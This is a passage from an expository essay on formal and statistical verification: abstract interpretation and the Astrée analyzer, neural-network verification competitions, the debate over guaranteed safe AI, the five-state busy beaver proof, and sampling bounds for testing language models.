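Tests of a trained agent cover only the situations that someone thought to try. Makers of flight software want stronger evidence, a proof that certain errors never happen. Abstract interpretation, which the computer scientists Patrick Cousot and Radhia Cousot introduced in 1977, can supply such proofs. It runs a program on sets of possible values instead of single values. When a set becomes too complicated to track exactly, the method replaces it with a larger, simpler set that includes every value that can occur and possibly some that can't.

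### Proving where a loop ends

Consider a program in which the whole number x starts at 0 and grows by 2 for as long as it is below 100:

```
x = 0
while x < 100:
    x = x + 2
```

The simplest analysis keeps track of only the lowest and highest values that x could have at the top of the loop:

1. When the program first reaches the loop, x is 0, so the interval is [0, 0].
2. After one pass x is 2. The analysis combines this with the starting value and rounds outward to [0, 2], which also contains 1.
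3. Further passes give [0, 4], [0, 6] and so on. Continuing this way would take about 50 rounds here and might never finish for other loops. The analysis therefore applies widening, which replaces an upper limit that keeps growing with infinity. The interval becomes [0, ∞).
4. The analysis checks that this interval covers every later pass. Only values up to 99 enter the loop again, and adding 2 gives values from 2 to 101, all of which are inside the interval.
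5. This check also shows that x can never exceed 101. The analysis uses it to tighten the interval to [0, 101], a step called narrowing.
6. The loop ends only when x is at least 100, so the final value is 100 or 101.

The true final value is 100. If a programmer claims that x ends at exactly 100, the analysis can't prove the claim and raises a false alarm, a warning about a program that does have the property. The 101 comes from adding 2 to 99, which the interval includes because it can't leave out the odd numbers between its endpoints. Tracking evenness as well fixes this. Zero is even and adding 2 keeps x even, so the analysis can rule out 101 and prove the claim.

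Because of outward rounding, no run can produce a value outside the final set. This analysis is therefore sound, meaning that it never declares a false property proved. It is compatible with Rice's theorem because it sometimes returns "don't know". The slides for Brown University's *Topics in Programming Languages* describe the aim as algorithms that are "wrong in a predictable way".

Tracking evenness does not remove every false alarm. If x grows by 3 instead of 2, it ends at 102, but the analysis finds only that it ends between 100 and 102. Evenness doesn't help because x alternates between even and odd. Tracking the remainder after division by 3 would give the exact answer for this program, but not for every other one. Engineers mainly care whether the checker works on the programs people write.

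### Fitting an analyzer to Airbus software

*A Static Analyzer for Large Safety-Critical Software* (Blanchet, Mauborgne and colleagues, 2003) presents a checker built for one family of programs. The analyzer, later known as Astrée, looks for run-time errors in the programming language C, such as dividing by zero, reading past the end of a list or computing a number too large to store. An error of the last kind led to the loss of the first Ariane 5 rocket (IEEE Control Systems Society, 2019). The rules of C already define these errors, so nobody had to write a separate description of what the software should do.

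The main program had 132,000 lines and about 10,000 variables that lasted for the whole run. While running, it repeated a single loop that read inputs, computed outputs and waited for the next clock tick. Programs in this family do not allocate memory while running, and they make little use of some other C features that are hard to analyze. Even so, the analyzer that Blanchet and colleagues started with raised 1,200 false alarms. They estimated that if 5% of the checks in a program of a few hundred thousand lines raised false alarms, ruling out errors by hand would take several person-years.

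They began with a program that had run for ten years without a run-time error, so they could presume that every alarm was false. They traced each alarm back to the information the analyzer was missing, then added a new way to describe sets of values. For instance, some variables count events that can happen at most once per tick. The analyzer cannot bound such a counter using intervals alone, but it can compare the counter with the number of ticks, which is limited by the maximum operating time of the aircraft's system. For digital filters, which smooth a signal by combining its recent values, they added a description that keeps pairs of values inside an ellipse. Elsewhere, the program recorded whether a number was zero and checked that record before dividing, so the analyzer had to track the connection between the record and the number.

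Widening also needed adjustment. Suppose a variable starts at 0 and at each tick becomes half its old value plus 10. It goes through 10, 15 and 17.5 and never reaches 20. Ordinary widening raises its upper limit to infinity, and narrowing cannot lower it, because half of infinity plus 10 is still infinity. Astrée instead raises the limit through a series of thresholds. If these are powers of two, it first tries 16, which fails because a value of 16 would become 18 at the next tick. It then tries 32, which works because a value of 32 would become 26.

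These changes reduced the 1,200 false alarms to 11, and to three on some versions of the program. An analysis took 1 hour and 40 minutes on an ordinary computer of the time, or 40 minutes when it reused information from an earlier run about which groups of variables were worth tracking together. The facts that Astrée established about the main loop filled a text file of more than 4.5 megabytes. Astrée needed tens of thousands of these smaller facts to support the one-sentence property "no run-time error ever occurs".

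In *Astrée*, Delmas and Souyris describe using the analyzer as engineers at Airbus. Their program had about 200,000 lines, and each analysis took about six hours. The first analysis raised 467 alarms. Many came from a single operation, which made the analyzer's ranges grow by a factor of 200 or more each time the program applied it. The engineers could not fix this themselves, so they sent a small example to Astrée's developers, who added an option to widen less often, which reduced the number of alarms to 327.

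Many of the remaining alarms came from a function that divides by the difference between two neighboring entries in a table. Astrée's analysis had lost the information that the entries were neighbors, so it could not rule out a difference of zero. The engineers set it to analyze each table position separately, which reduced the total to 11 alarms. At least one of these was real, because the program checked two hardware readings before dividing by their sum, but the readings could change between the check and the division. The engineers eventually eliminated all the alarms.

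The analysis took more manual work at the edge of the family. Delmas and Souyris also analyzed a program that converts data between formats. It reads a starting position of up to 1,117 and a number of entries of up to 342. Astrée combined the two maximums and raised an alarm that the program might read position 1,458. No run goes past 1,118, because large starting positions never occur with large numbers of entries. To remove this one alarm, the engineers had to write new instructions and the developers had to make another change.

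Later analyses reached zero false alarms on larger programs. *The parallel implementation of the Astrée static analyzer* lists two flight-control programs of 70,000 and 380,000 lines, which took 1 hour and 10½ hours to analyze. The IEEE Control Systems Society reports that analyzing the Airbus A380's flight-control code took 14 hours. *Static Analysis of Run-Time Errors in Embedded Real-Time Parallel C Programs* (2012) reports zero false alarms for Airbus programs of up to a million lines. It also says that Astrée accepts many other C programs but cannot analyze most of them precisely and efficiently.

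In terms of the grid example, Astrée proves a property of every run without predicting the exact output of any of them. The proof assumes that inputs stay within ranges the engineers supply. It covers only run-time errors, so a program that passes could still steer an aircraft incorrectly.

### Bounding the output of a neural network

The same method applies to neural networks. A network with a fixed number of layers has no loops, so it needs no widening, but intervals lose precision in another way. Many networks use a function called ReLU, which returns its input if that is positive and 0 otherwise. Take the tiny network

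$$f(x) = \text{ReLU}(x) + \text{ReLU}(-x), \qquad -1 \leq x \leq 1.$$

The output is the distance of x from zero and never exceeds 1. Interval arithmetic gives a range from 0 to 2, because each of the two terms can be anywhere from 0 to 1 and the method ignores how they are related. An output of 2 would require x to be 1 and −1 at once. Blanchet and colleagues had the same problem with X − 0.2X for X between 0 and 1. Interval arithmetic gives a range from −0.2 to 1, while rewriting the expression as 0.8X gives the correct range, from 0 to 0.8.

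We can recover the true bound by splitting the problem into cases. If x is at least 0, the second term is 0 and the sum is at most 1. If x is at most 0, the first term is 0 and the sum is again at most 1. Enough splitting always works for a ReLU network, but every unit whose input might be positive or negative can double the number of cases.

The other way is to bound each term by a straight line. For x between −1 and 1, ReLU(x) is at most (x + 1)/2 and ReLU(−x) is at most (1 − x)/2. When we add these limits, x cancels out:

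$$f(x) \leq \frac{x+1}{2} + \frac{1-x}{2} = 1.$$

This proves the exact bound without splitting. The best current tools carry such lines through every layer of a network and split cases only when the resulting bounds are too loose.

### Collision-avoidance networks and the cost of exact answers

The standard test for these tools is ACAS Xu, a set of 45 small networks that advise aircraft on how to turn to avoid a collision. Each network has 300 ReLU units and about 13,000 parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. It takes five numbers that describe the positions and motion of the aircraft and scores five possible pieces of advice. The researchers check, for example, that the score for "no conflict" stays below a fixed threshold whenever the other aircraft is far away and much slower. This property covers infinitely many situations, so nobody could check it by testing them one at a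 time.

An exact check has to account for which units are on and which are off. With 300 units there are up to $2^{300}$ combinations, far too many to try one by one. Guy Katz and colleagues, who introduced the ACAS Xu properties as a test in 2017, proved that exact checking of ReLU networks is NP-complete. Most researchers believe that no method can always solve such problems quickly.

Checking a network can be hard because a network can encode a logic puzzle. Take a formula made of many clauses, such as "a is true, or b is true, or c is false", where the puzzle is whether all the clauses can hold together. If 1 stands for true and 0 for false, then ReLU(c − a − b) is 1 when this clause fails and 0 when it holds. One output of the network adds up these terms for all the clauses. The inputs range from 0 to 1, and a second output adds up x − ReLU(2x − 1) over every input x, which gives zero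 only if each input is exactly 0 or 1. Some input makes both outputs zero if and only if the formula can be true, so anyone who could always check networks quickly could also solve these puzzles quickly.

Like other worst-case limits, this one doesn't determine how hard the networks of practical interest are to check. When Katz and colleagues first checked the ACAS Xu properties, some checks took seconds and others took days or never finished. In 2026 three tools settled all 186 questions with a limit of 116 seconds for each, proving the property in 139 cases and finding a counterexample in the other 47.

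### The 2026 verification competition

*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen et al., 2026) describes the annual contest that produced these results. The main part had 3,373 questions, each about whether a network has a certain property. Tools had a limited time to prove the property or find a counterexample. The winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164, or 94%, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. The table shows its results for some of the networks.

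| Networks | Parameters | Questions the winner settled |
|---|---|---|
| Controller for a simulated drone | 275 | 80 of 80 |
| Sentence classifiers | 4,000 | 1,080 of 1,080 |
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 186 of 186 |
| Traffic-sign classifiers | 0.9 to 1.7 million | 36 of 45, all by counterexample |
| CIFAR-100 image classifiers | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 160 of 200 |
| TinyImageNet image classifier | 3.6 million | 177 of 200 |
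| VGG16 image classifier | 138 million | 18 of 18 |

The number of parameters is a poor guide to how hard a question is. VGG16 is by far the largest network in the table, but Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, explain that in some of its questions only a single pixel can change. For an image classifier, the question is usually whether slightly altering one particular image could change the network's answer, and a proof for that image gives no guarantee about other images. The ACAS Xu properties cover much larger regions of possible inputs, which is feasible partly because those networks have only five inputs.

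The sentence classifiers come closest to the uses of a chatbot. One is meant to detect when a user asks a chatbot whether it is a robot. A language model first turns each sentence into 30 numbers, and a small network classifies those numbers. The tools check whether the network correctly classifies every point in a box around the numbers for a sentence and several rewordings of it. In 662 of the 1,080 cases, the network misclassified a point in the box. Such a point may not correspond to any real sentence, and even a successful proof doesn't cover the language model that produced the numbers.

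Today's language models are far larger than any network in the competition. Leading companies generally do not publish the sizes of their models, but Kimi K2, an open model that Moonshot AI released in 2025, has about a trillion parameters, roughly 7,000 times as many as VGG16. Language models also use the transformer design, which is harder to analyze than a plain ReLU network. The competition's benchmark for transformers that classify images uses networks with at most 76,000 parameters, and Kaulen and colleagues note that its designers made them shallow and narrow to keep the task manageable. The largest network in the competition was the same in 2025 and 2026, so the results give no sign of a rapid move toward larger ones.

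The tools can also give wrong answers. NeuralSAT, which came fourth, had 94 answers that the organizers counted as incorrect or as lacking a valid counterexample, and the winner had one. Even if a method is sound, the program that implements it can contain a bug. Ladner and colleagues therefore want future tools to produce a proof with each positive answer, so that a separate program can check it.

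### The dispute over guaranteed safe AI

In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), David Dalrymple and colleagues proposed seeking guarantees about much more capable systems. Their approach combines a mathematical model of how a system affects the world, a specification of which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that checks whether the system meets the specification in that model. They argue that AI systems in critical roles should meet standards at least as strict as those for other critical infrastructure. Above some level of risk or capability, developers would have to show that a system is safe before others accepted it. They think this research direction is feasible and could still produce competitive systems.

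Critics doubt that anyone can describe the world well enough to prove a general AI system safe. For the Airbus software, that description was little more than a list of ranges for hardware inputs and a maximum operating time. A general AI system might give medical advice, write software for strangers or run a laboratory, so a model of its effects would have to include how patients' bodies, other programs and other people respond. If the model leaves out something that matters, the system can still cause a disaster even if the proof has no errors.

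Defenders can answer that a model does not have to be exact. As with intervals, it can round outward, for example by allowing for every response to a drug that doctors consider possible. A proof would then hold whichever of those responses occurs. But the more possibilities the model allows, the more often at least one will involve harm, and the verifier will reject systems that would have been safe. Engineers reduced false alarms on flight software by tracing each one to a fact that the analyzer had missed, but for human behavior, often nobody knows the missing fact.

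The other objection is that nobody can define harm precisely. Blanchet and colleagues avoided this problem by checking for errors that the rules of C define, but no comparable rules define harm to a person or a society. Melo and colleagues faced the same problem with their proposed judge.

A partial reply is to specify a narrower property that would prevent the worst outcomes. Designers might require a laboratory robot to make only chemicals on an approved list, which is much easier to state than "do no harm". The guarantee would then depend on the list, and on whether two approved chemicals could be dangerous together. This kind of specification suits systems with a narrow task and a limited set of actions. It may not cover a general assistant, which is useful because it can do things its designers did not list.

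Better verifiers would not resolve either objection, though verifiers are improving quickly. Vibecheck, which came second in the 2026 competition, settled 3,108 questions, and its developers made it in two months using Claude Code, an AI programming assistant. AI may therefore make proofs much less work to produce. People would still have to decide what to prove and whether the model of the world is accurate enough for the proof to matter.

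### Designing a system together with its proof

Melo and colleagues propose building systems from parts already proved aligned. Their proposal is one version of a broader argument that developers should design a system and its proof together. A programmer writing a calculator chooses each step for a reason, and those reasons can become the steps of a proof. On this view, it makes little sense to produce a huge, opaque network by brute force and hope to verify it afterward.

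Programming languages can help by leaving out features that make proofs difficult. Brown University's slides give the example of a search for orders above $100 from a particular customer. In SQL, a database query language, the system can safely test the two conditions in either order. In a general-purpose language such as Python, comparing two customer numbers might also print a message, so changing the order could change what the program does.

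The Airbus case shows that different people can produce a program and its proof. Blanchet and colleagues could not request changes to the code or see the high-level design from which most of it was generated automatically. Their analysis succeeded because the code kept to a narrow style. A finished neural network also has a regular structure that a verifier can use. The strongest argument for designing the program and proof together is therefore that checking is much easier when designers have planned for it.

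The drone controller from the competition shows how this can work for neural networks. Its developers trained it together with a second function that assigns a number, somewhat like an energy, to each state of the drone. If that number falls at every step, the drone must settle into stable flight, so the verifier only has to check single steps instead of entire flights. α,β-CROWN proved 68 of the 80 claims and found counterexamples to the other 12. But these proofs are about a simulated drone, whose motion is computed by a small network trained to approximate the real physics.

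Training a network to be easy to verify can also make it less accurate. Ladner and colleagues describe image classifiers trained so that a verifier can prove their answers stay correct when every pixel changes slightly. One of them, which sorts photographs into ten classes, correctly classified 83.5% of unaltered test images. A verifier could prove its answer correct for 66.0% of them when each pixel could change by up to 2/255 of its full range. A version trained to withstand changes four times as large correctly classified only 57.2% of unaltered images, and its answers could be proved correct for 35.5%. Across six such classifiers, the competition's winning tool still could not settle about 5% of 60,000 questions within 1,000 seconds each.

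## The busy beaver: settling every five-state program

The verifiers in the neural network competition ran out of time before settling some questions. In 2024, a group of volunteers settled every question in a much larger set by determining whether each Turing machine with five states and two symbols halts when started on a blank tape.

They did this to find the winner of a contest that the mathematician Tibor Radó devised in 1962. The contest is among Turing machines with $n$ states, and its one-line objective is to run as long as possible and then halt. A machine that runs forever does not count. Each cell of the tape holds a 0 or a 1, and all of them start as 0. The winner is called the busy beaver, and $S(n)$ is the number of steps it takes, including the one on which it halts.

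The two-state champion has four instructions:

| State | Reads 0 | Reads 1 |
|---|---|---|
| A | Write 1, move right, go to B | Write 1, move left, go to B |
| B | Write 1, move left, go to A | Halt |

Its whole run looks like this, with brackets around the cell that the machine is reading:

```
start    A    0  0 [0] 0
step 1   B    0  0  1 [0]
step 2   A    0  0 [1] 1
step 3   B    0 [0] 1  1
step 4   A   [0] 1  1  1
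step 5   B    1 [1] 1  1
step 6   halt
```

So $S(2) = 6$. The next values are $S(3) = 21$, $S(4) = 107$ and $S(5) = 47{,}176{,}870$. According to *Analysing Busy Beaver Machines (Or How to Find Ossified Ocelots)* (2026), Shen Lin and Radó analyzed the machines with up to three states, and Allen Brady and others later extended the results to four. Radó wrote in 1963 that the four-state case seemed "entirely hopeless at present", and Brady, who solved it, predicted in 1990 that nobody would ever prove the five-state value.

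### Why no algorithm computes the sequence

An algorithm that computed $S(n)$ for every $n$ would also solve the halting problem:

1. Take any Turing machine T and any input I. Build a two-symbol machine that starts on a blank tape, writes I in a suitable code and then does what T would do.
2. Count the states of the new machine. Call this number $n$ and compute $S(n)$.
3. Run the new machine for $S(n)$ steps.
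4. If it has halted, T halts on I. If it is still running, it has already outlasted every $n$-state machine that ever halts, so it will run forever.

No program can solve the halting problem, so no algorithm computes the sequence. The argument also works with any larger number in place of $S(n)$, so no algorithm can produce even an upper bound for every $n$.

### How the five-state champion works

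Heiner Marxen and Jürgen Buntrock found the five-state champion in 1989. Blanchard, Briggs and colleagues (2025), in *Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value*, give its table:

| State | Reads 0 | Reads 1 |
|---|---|---|
| A | Write 1, move right, go to B | Write 1, move left, go to C |
| B | Write 1, move right, go to C | Write 1, move right, go to B |
| C | Write 1, move right, go to D | Write 0, move left, go to E |
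| D | Write 1, move left, go to A | Write 1, move left, go to D |
| E | Halt | Write 0, move left, go to A |

From time to time the tape holds a single unbroken block of $x$ 1s, and the machine is in state A on the blank cell just to the left of the block. The blank starting tape is the case $x = 0$. What happens next depends on the remainder when $x$ is divided by 3:

$$x \to \begin{cases} (5x+18)/3 & \text{if the remainder is 0,} \\ (5x+22)/3 & \text{if the remainder is 1,} \\ \text{halt} & \text{if the remainder is 2.} \end{cases}$$

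The remainder matters because of how the machine crosses the block. It moves right over the 1s, adds some more at the far end, then comes back one cell at a time, cycling through the states A, C and E. Its state when it reaches the blank cell on the left depends on $x$, and if that state is E, the machine halts.

Starting from a blank tape, the block grows as follows:

0 → 6 → 16 → 34 → 64 → 114 → 196 → 334 → 564 → 946 → 1,584 → 2,646 → 4,416 → 7,366 → 12,284

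Dividing 12,284 by 3 leaves a remainder of 2, so the machine crosses the block once more and halts. The first stage, from 0 to 6, takes 15 steps. The stage from 7,366 to 12,284 takes 30,196,527 steps, which is 64% of the whole run.

This process resembles the 3x + 1 problem, also called the Collatz problem, which treats even and odd numbers differently. The objective doesn't involve remainders or multiplying by 5/3. As with the automata that Wolfram evolved for long lifetimes, someone who knew only the objective could not have worked out the winner's mechanism. They could have reasoned that the winner must take a long time to meet some stopping condition, but many mechanisms fit that description.

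The champion's long run also looks like luck. After the starting value, 13 numbers in a row had a remainder other than 2. If the remainders were random, this would happen only about once in 195 tries, but the longest-running of millions of machines is likely to be a lucky one.

Typical machines are a poor guide to the winner. Among the 48,379,894 halting machines that Blanchard and colleagues had to consider, all but 183 stopped within about 4,100 steps. Finding one that ran longer by random sampling would take about 264,000 draws on average.

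### Reducing trillions of machines to 181 million

To prove that the 1989 machine was the winner, researchers had to show that every other five-state machine either halts sooner or never halts. In 2022 Tristan Stérin created bbchallenge, an online project to do this. Most of its contributors had no academic position, and some remain anonymous.

A five-state table has ten entries. Each entry can be any combination of two symbols, two directions and five next states, or it can be a halt, so there are $21^{10}$ possible tables, or about 16.7 trillion. Most of them differ only in ways that have no effect. To avoid checking the same behavior repeatedly, the collaboration used a method that Brady had introduced in the 1960s:

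1. Start with an empty table and run the machine until it needs an entry that is missing.
2. Make one copy of the machine for each way of filling in that entry.
3. Run each copy until it needs another missing entry, and repeat.

If a machine runs forever without using some of its entries, those entries make no difference. For example, a machine whose first instruction is "write 0, move right, stay in A" will move right along the blank tape forever. Its other nine entries can be anything, so that one machine stands for $21^9$ tables, or about 794 billion. The method also keeps only one of any group of machines that differ only in the names of their states or are mirror images of one another. These reductions left 181,385,789 machines.

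The collaborators then wrote programs they called deciders. A decider always finishes and reports that a machine halts, that it never halts, or that the answer is unknown. Since no decider can work for every machine, the collaborators applied several in turn.

| Method | Machines settled |
|---|---|
| Running the machine and looking for a loop | 175,373,810 |
| Collecting short local patterns of the tape | 6,005,142 |
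| Treating repeated blocks as repeating any number of times | 6,577 |
| Describing the possible tapes with finite automata | 40 |
| Running the machine for up to 47,176,870 steps | 183 |
| Matching it to a machine already settled | 24 |
| Writing an individual proof | 13 |

In most of the loops, the machine repeats the same behavior farther and farther along the tape, like a glider in the Game of Life, rather than returning to exactly the same tape.

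### A decider that looks at three cells at a time

The second method in the table is a form of abstract interpretation that replaces the full tape with a small window around the machine's head. A three-state machine with one halting instruction shows how it works:

| State | Reads 0 | Reads 1 |
|---|---|---|
| A | Write 1, move right, go to B | Write 1, move left, go to A |
| B | Write 1, move left, go to C | Write 1, move right, go to B |
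| C | Halt | Write 1, move left, go to A |

This machine sweeps back and forth over a block of 1s and adds another 1 at each end. Each sweep is longer than the last, so the run never settles into a loop. To prove that it never halts, we need to show that the machine never reads a 0 in state C.

The simplest version of the decider uses a three-cell window containing the cell being read and its two neighbors. When the head moves, a new cell enters the window at one edge, and the decider has to allow for every value that cell might hold. So for each side, it keeps a list of the values that have left the window there. Both lists start with 0, the symbol for blank tape.

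1. At the start, A reads 0 in the window 000. It writes 1 and moves right, so B reads 0 with a 1 on its left. The new cell on the right can only be 0, so the window is 100.
2. B writes 1 and moves left. C now reads the 1 that A wrote, in the window 011.
3. C writes 1 and moves left, so A reads 0 in the window 001. The 1 on C's right has dropped out of view, so the decider adds 1 to the list for the right-hand side.
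4. A writes 1 and moves right. B reads 1, and the new cell on its right may be 0 or 1, which gives the windows 110 and 111.
5. The decider also returns to the first window, because the list for the right-hand side has grown. It now has to allow for B in the window 101 as well.

Continuing in this way produces 11 combinations of state and window, after which nothing new appears:

| State | Possible windows |
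|---|---|
| A | 000, 001, 011, 101, 111 |
| B | 100, 101, 110, 111 |
| C | 011, 111 |

The middle digit is 1 in both of C's windows, so the machine never halts. Two of the 11 combinations, A with 101 and B with 101, never occur in the actual run, because the block of 1s never has a gap. These extra combinations don't affect the result here, but for other machines they can include a halting instruction that the machine never reaches, and the decider then has to return "unknown".

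Longer windows remove some of these failures, and so does recording in each cell the states and symbols from the machine's earlier visits. Blanchard and colleagues report that plain windows settled about 5.1 million machines and that adding these histories settled nearly 900,000 more. Together, the two methods settled 99.89% of the non-halting machines that the search for loops missed.

### The last 13 machines and the Coq proof

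Every decider failed on thirteen machines. Georgi Georgiev, a programmer known as Skelet, had already singled them out in 2003. His own program left 43 machines unsettled, and he marked some besides these thirteen as easy to prove by hand.

One of the 13, Skelet #1, falls into a loop, but only after about $5.4 \times 10^{51}$ steps, and each repetition takes more than eight billion steps. Contributors found the loop by proving rules that let them skip long stretches of the run. Skelet #10 keeps two counters that represent numbers as sums of Fibonacci numbers (1, 2, 3, 5, 8 and so on), and it would halt if the counters ever differed. Skelet #17, the last to be settled, stores a list of numbers and would halt only if the first two became 0 while all the rest were even.

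A contributor known as mxdys completed the proof in 2024 in Coq, a program that checks every step of a formal proof. The Coq proof lists the machines, proves the deciders correct, runs them, and includes the 13 individual proofs. Checking it takes about 45 minutes on 13 processor cores. A reader who trusts Coq has to read only a 121-line file to confirm that the theorem is stated correctly.

This is much stronger evidence than Brady had for four states. Brady examined printouts of the last few machines and determined "to the author's satisfaction" that none would ever stop. The Coq proof also confirmed Brady's four-state value.

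The five-state result does not conflict with the undecidability of halting. No single method works for machines of every size, but there are only finitely many five-state machines, and people could keep adding methods until they had settled every one. No one could have predicted from the theorem how much work this would take or whether it would succeed. Blanchard and colleagues call it surprising and lucky that no five-state machine turned out to depend on a very hard mathematical problem.

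### Six states and Antihydra

That luck did not extend to six states, where the same method of listing machines produces about 33 billion. By BusyBeaverWiki's count, the number still unsettled has fallen from 1,458,704 in May 2023 to 1,303 on October 30, 2026. BusyBeaverWiki's *BB(6)* reduces this to 608 by counting each group of equivalent machines once.

The current six-state champion, which mxdys found in June 2025, runs for at least about

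$$10 \uparrow\uparrow 10 \uparrow\uparrow 10 \uparrow\uparrow 8.1$$

steps. The double arrow stands for a tower of powers, so $10 \uparrow\uparrow 3$ is $10^{10^{10}}$. The champion's running time is a tower of 10s whose height is another such tower, and the height of that one is itself a tower of about eight 10s. As the computer scientist Scott Aaronson recounts in *BusyBeaver(6) is really quite large*, the record from 2022 was a single tower of fifteen 10s. Nobody can run these machines to the end. Researchers instead prove rules like the one for the five-state champion and use them to work out when the machine will stop.

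Such rules do not always give an answer. In June 2024 contributors isolated a six-state machine that they named Antihydra. It follows a simple rule, starting from 8: replace an even number $x$ with $3x/2$, and an odd number with $(3x-1)/2$. The sequence begins

8 → 12 → 18 → 27 → 40 → 60 → 90 → 135 → 202 → 303.

Antihydra halts if and only if, at some point, the sequence has contained more than twice as many odd numbers as even ones. We can track this with a counter that starts at 0, rises by 2 for each even number and falls by 1 for each odd one. The machine halts if the counter drops below 0. After the ten numbers above, the counter is at 11.

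If even and odd numbers were equally likely, the counter would tend to rise. Let $p$ be the probability that it ever falls one level below where it is now. Half the time it does so at once. The other half of the time it rises by 2 and must then fall three levels, so

$$p = \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{2}p^3.$$

The relevant solution is $p = (\sqrt{5}-1)/2$, or about 0.618. Contributors have followed the counter to more than a billion, and the chance that it ever drops below 0 from there is $p^{1{,}073{,}720{,}885}$, or about $10^{-224{,}394{,}395}$.

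This makes it overwhelmingly plausible that Antihydra runs forever, but does not prove it, because the numbers follow a fixed rule and are not random. Blanchard and colleagues warn that poor models of this kind have predicted certain halting for machines that provably never halt. The collaboration calls machines like Antihydra Cryptids because deciding whether they halt appears to require solving a hard mathematical problem. BusyBeaverWiki lists other six-state Cryptids that almost certainly halt, though nobody can prove it. Contributors estimate that one more has a 2/5 chance of halting. Finding $S(6)$ requires determining whether each of these machines halts.

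### What AI has contributed

The five-state proof was the work of people, but BusyBeaverWiki reports that AI has helped with a substantial portion of the six-state machines, especially the last thousand. Dos Santos, Veeriah and colleagues (2026), in *At the Limits of Computability*, describe a system at Google DeepMind that looks for rules like Antihydra's without human help. It has four stages:

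1. A program runs a machine for five million steps and finds the tape patterns that recur most often.
2. A language model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, writes code that predicts how each pattern changes from one appearance to the next.
3. If the code predicts every recorded change correctly, the model drafts a proof of the rule.
4. An agent turns the draft into a proof that the proof assistant Lean can check.

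In the second stage, the model can also start the machine from tapes it chooses. This is necessary because the run from a blank tape may never reach the case that matters most. Antihydra, for example, may run for billions of steps without reaching its halting case, so rules based only on its observed behavior would leave that case out.

The system found and proved new rules for 11 six-state machines that had no documented analysis. The rules reduce whether each machine halts to an exact question about numbers but do not answer it, so Dos Santos and colleagues provisionally class all 11 as Cryptids. A complete and simple description of these machines' behavior is still not enough to predict whether they halt.

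### Machines that standard set theory cannot settle

For larger machines, even the usual axioms of mathematics are not enough to settle every case. One 25-state machine halts if and only if Goldbach's conjecture is false, that is, if some even number above 2 is not the sum of two primes. Proving the value of $S(25)$ would therefore settle the conjecture.

Other machines search for a contradiction in Zermelo–Fraenkel set theory (ZF), the standard foundation of mathematics. Such a machine lists every proof from ZF's axioms and halts if one of them proves that 0 = 1. If the axioms are consistent, the machine runs forever, but ZF cannot prove that it does, because Gödel's second incompleteness theorem implies that ZF cannot prove its own consistency. ZF therefore also cannot prove the value of $S(n)$ for machines of that size.

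Blanchard and colleagues cite a machine of this kind with 748 states. The record has since fallen quickly. On October 20, 2026, the Mastodon user theHigherGeometer (2026) reported one with 230 states for ZFC, which is ZF with one further axiom. BusyBeaverWiki's *Logical independence* now gives 215 states as the limit for ZF. In November, someone used GPT-6 Astra to find a 192-state machine that tests New Foundations, as theHigherGeometer also reported. That set theory is weaker than ZF, so the machine does not lower the record for the standard axioms.

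The smallest number of states $n$ for which ZF cannot prove the value of $S(n)$ is therefore at least 6 and at most 215. Aaronson conjectures that ZF already cannot prove the value of $S(20)$.

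## Language models: estimating rare behavior from samples

A random sample of the five-state Turing machines that halt would show that nearly all of them stop within a few thousand steps, but it probably wouldn't reveal that one runs for 47 million.

Statistical checking means running a system many times to bound how often a behavior occurs, with a stated confidence. Language models are far too large for the tools that prove facts about neural networks, so developers rely heavily on such tests.

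### How many runs a claim requires

Suppose each run of a system fails with the same unknown probability $p$, and no run affects another. The chance of seeing no failures in $n$ runs is $(1-p)^n$. To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record, we set this chance to 5%:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, and the logarithm of $1-p$ is close to $-p$ when $p$ is small. Statisticians call this the rule of three. After 3,000 runs without a failure, a tester can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 1 in 1,000. Here, 95% confidence means that if the true rate were 1 in 1,000 or higher, at most about 5% of such tests would find no failures. For 99% confidence, the 3 becomes 4.6.

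Measuring a rate, as opposed to showing that it is low, usually takes more runs. Let $\hat{p}$ be the share of $n$ runs in which a behavior occurs. Hoeffding's inequality limits how often this share will be far from the true rate:

$$\Pr\big(|\hat{p} - p| \geq \varepsilon\big) \leq 2e^{-2n\varepsilon^2}.$$

To get within 0.01 of the true rate with 95% confidence, we need the right-hand side to be at most 0.05, which gives $n \geq \ln(40)/(2 \times 0.01^2)$, or about 18,400 runs. Halving the error takes four times as many runs.

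Neither formula depends on the size of the program, so the same 18,400 runs are enough for a drone controller with 275 parameters and for a language model with a trillion, although each run of the language model takes much more computation. The tester also doesn't need to see the code or know the objective. But sampling gives only a rate, whereas a sound proof covers every input.

The tester must also be able to tell from each run whether the system failed. Sampling can therefore estimate how often a program fails within an hour, but not how often it would fail if it ran forever.

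### Stopping when the evidence is sufficient

Engineers use the same approach on mathematical models of systems such as computer networks, and call it statistical model checking. Ordinary model checking calculates probabilities from all the states a system can reach, but the number of states often grows too fast for this to be feasible. The manual page *Statistical Model Checking* explains that PRISM, a widely used tool, can instead simulate random runs without building the full set of states.

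In *Probabilistic Verification of Discrete Event Systems Using Acceptance Sampling*, Younes and Simmons (2002) test whether a property holds with at least a given probability. The tester sets one limit on the chance of rejecting a true claim and another on the chance of accepting a false one. No practical sample can distinguish a probability just above the threshold from one just below it, so the tester also chooses a narrow range around the threshold in which either answer is acceptable.

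The number of runs need not be fixed in advance. Abraham Wald published a test in 1945 that checks the evidence after every run. Suppose we want to distinguish a success rate of at least 99% from one of at most 97%, with about a 5% chance of each kind of error:

1. Start with a ratio of 1. The ratio measures how much better a 97% success rate explains the results than a 99% rate does.
2. After each success, multiply the ratio by 0.97/0.99, or about 0.98. After each failure, multiply it by 0.03/0.01 = 3.
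3. If the ratio falls to 1/19, accept the system. If it rises to 19, reject it. Otherwise, run the system again.

In Wald's test, a system that never fails passes after 145 runs, and one that fails its first three runs is rejected immediately. Each failure adds about 54 to the number of successes needed to pass. A test with a fixed number of runs would need about 500 for the same error limits. Wald's test can take longer if the system's true success rate is between 97% and 99%.

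### Failure rates too low to test

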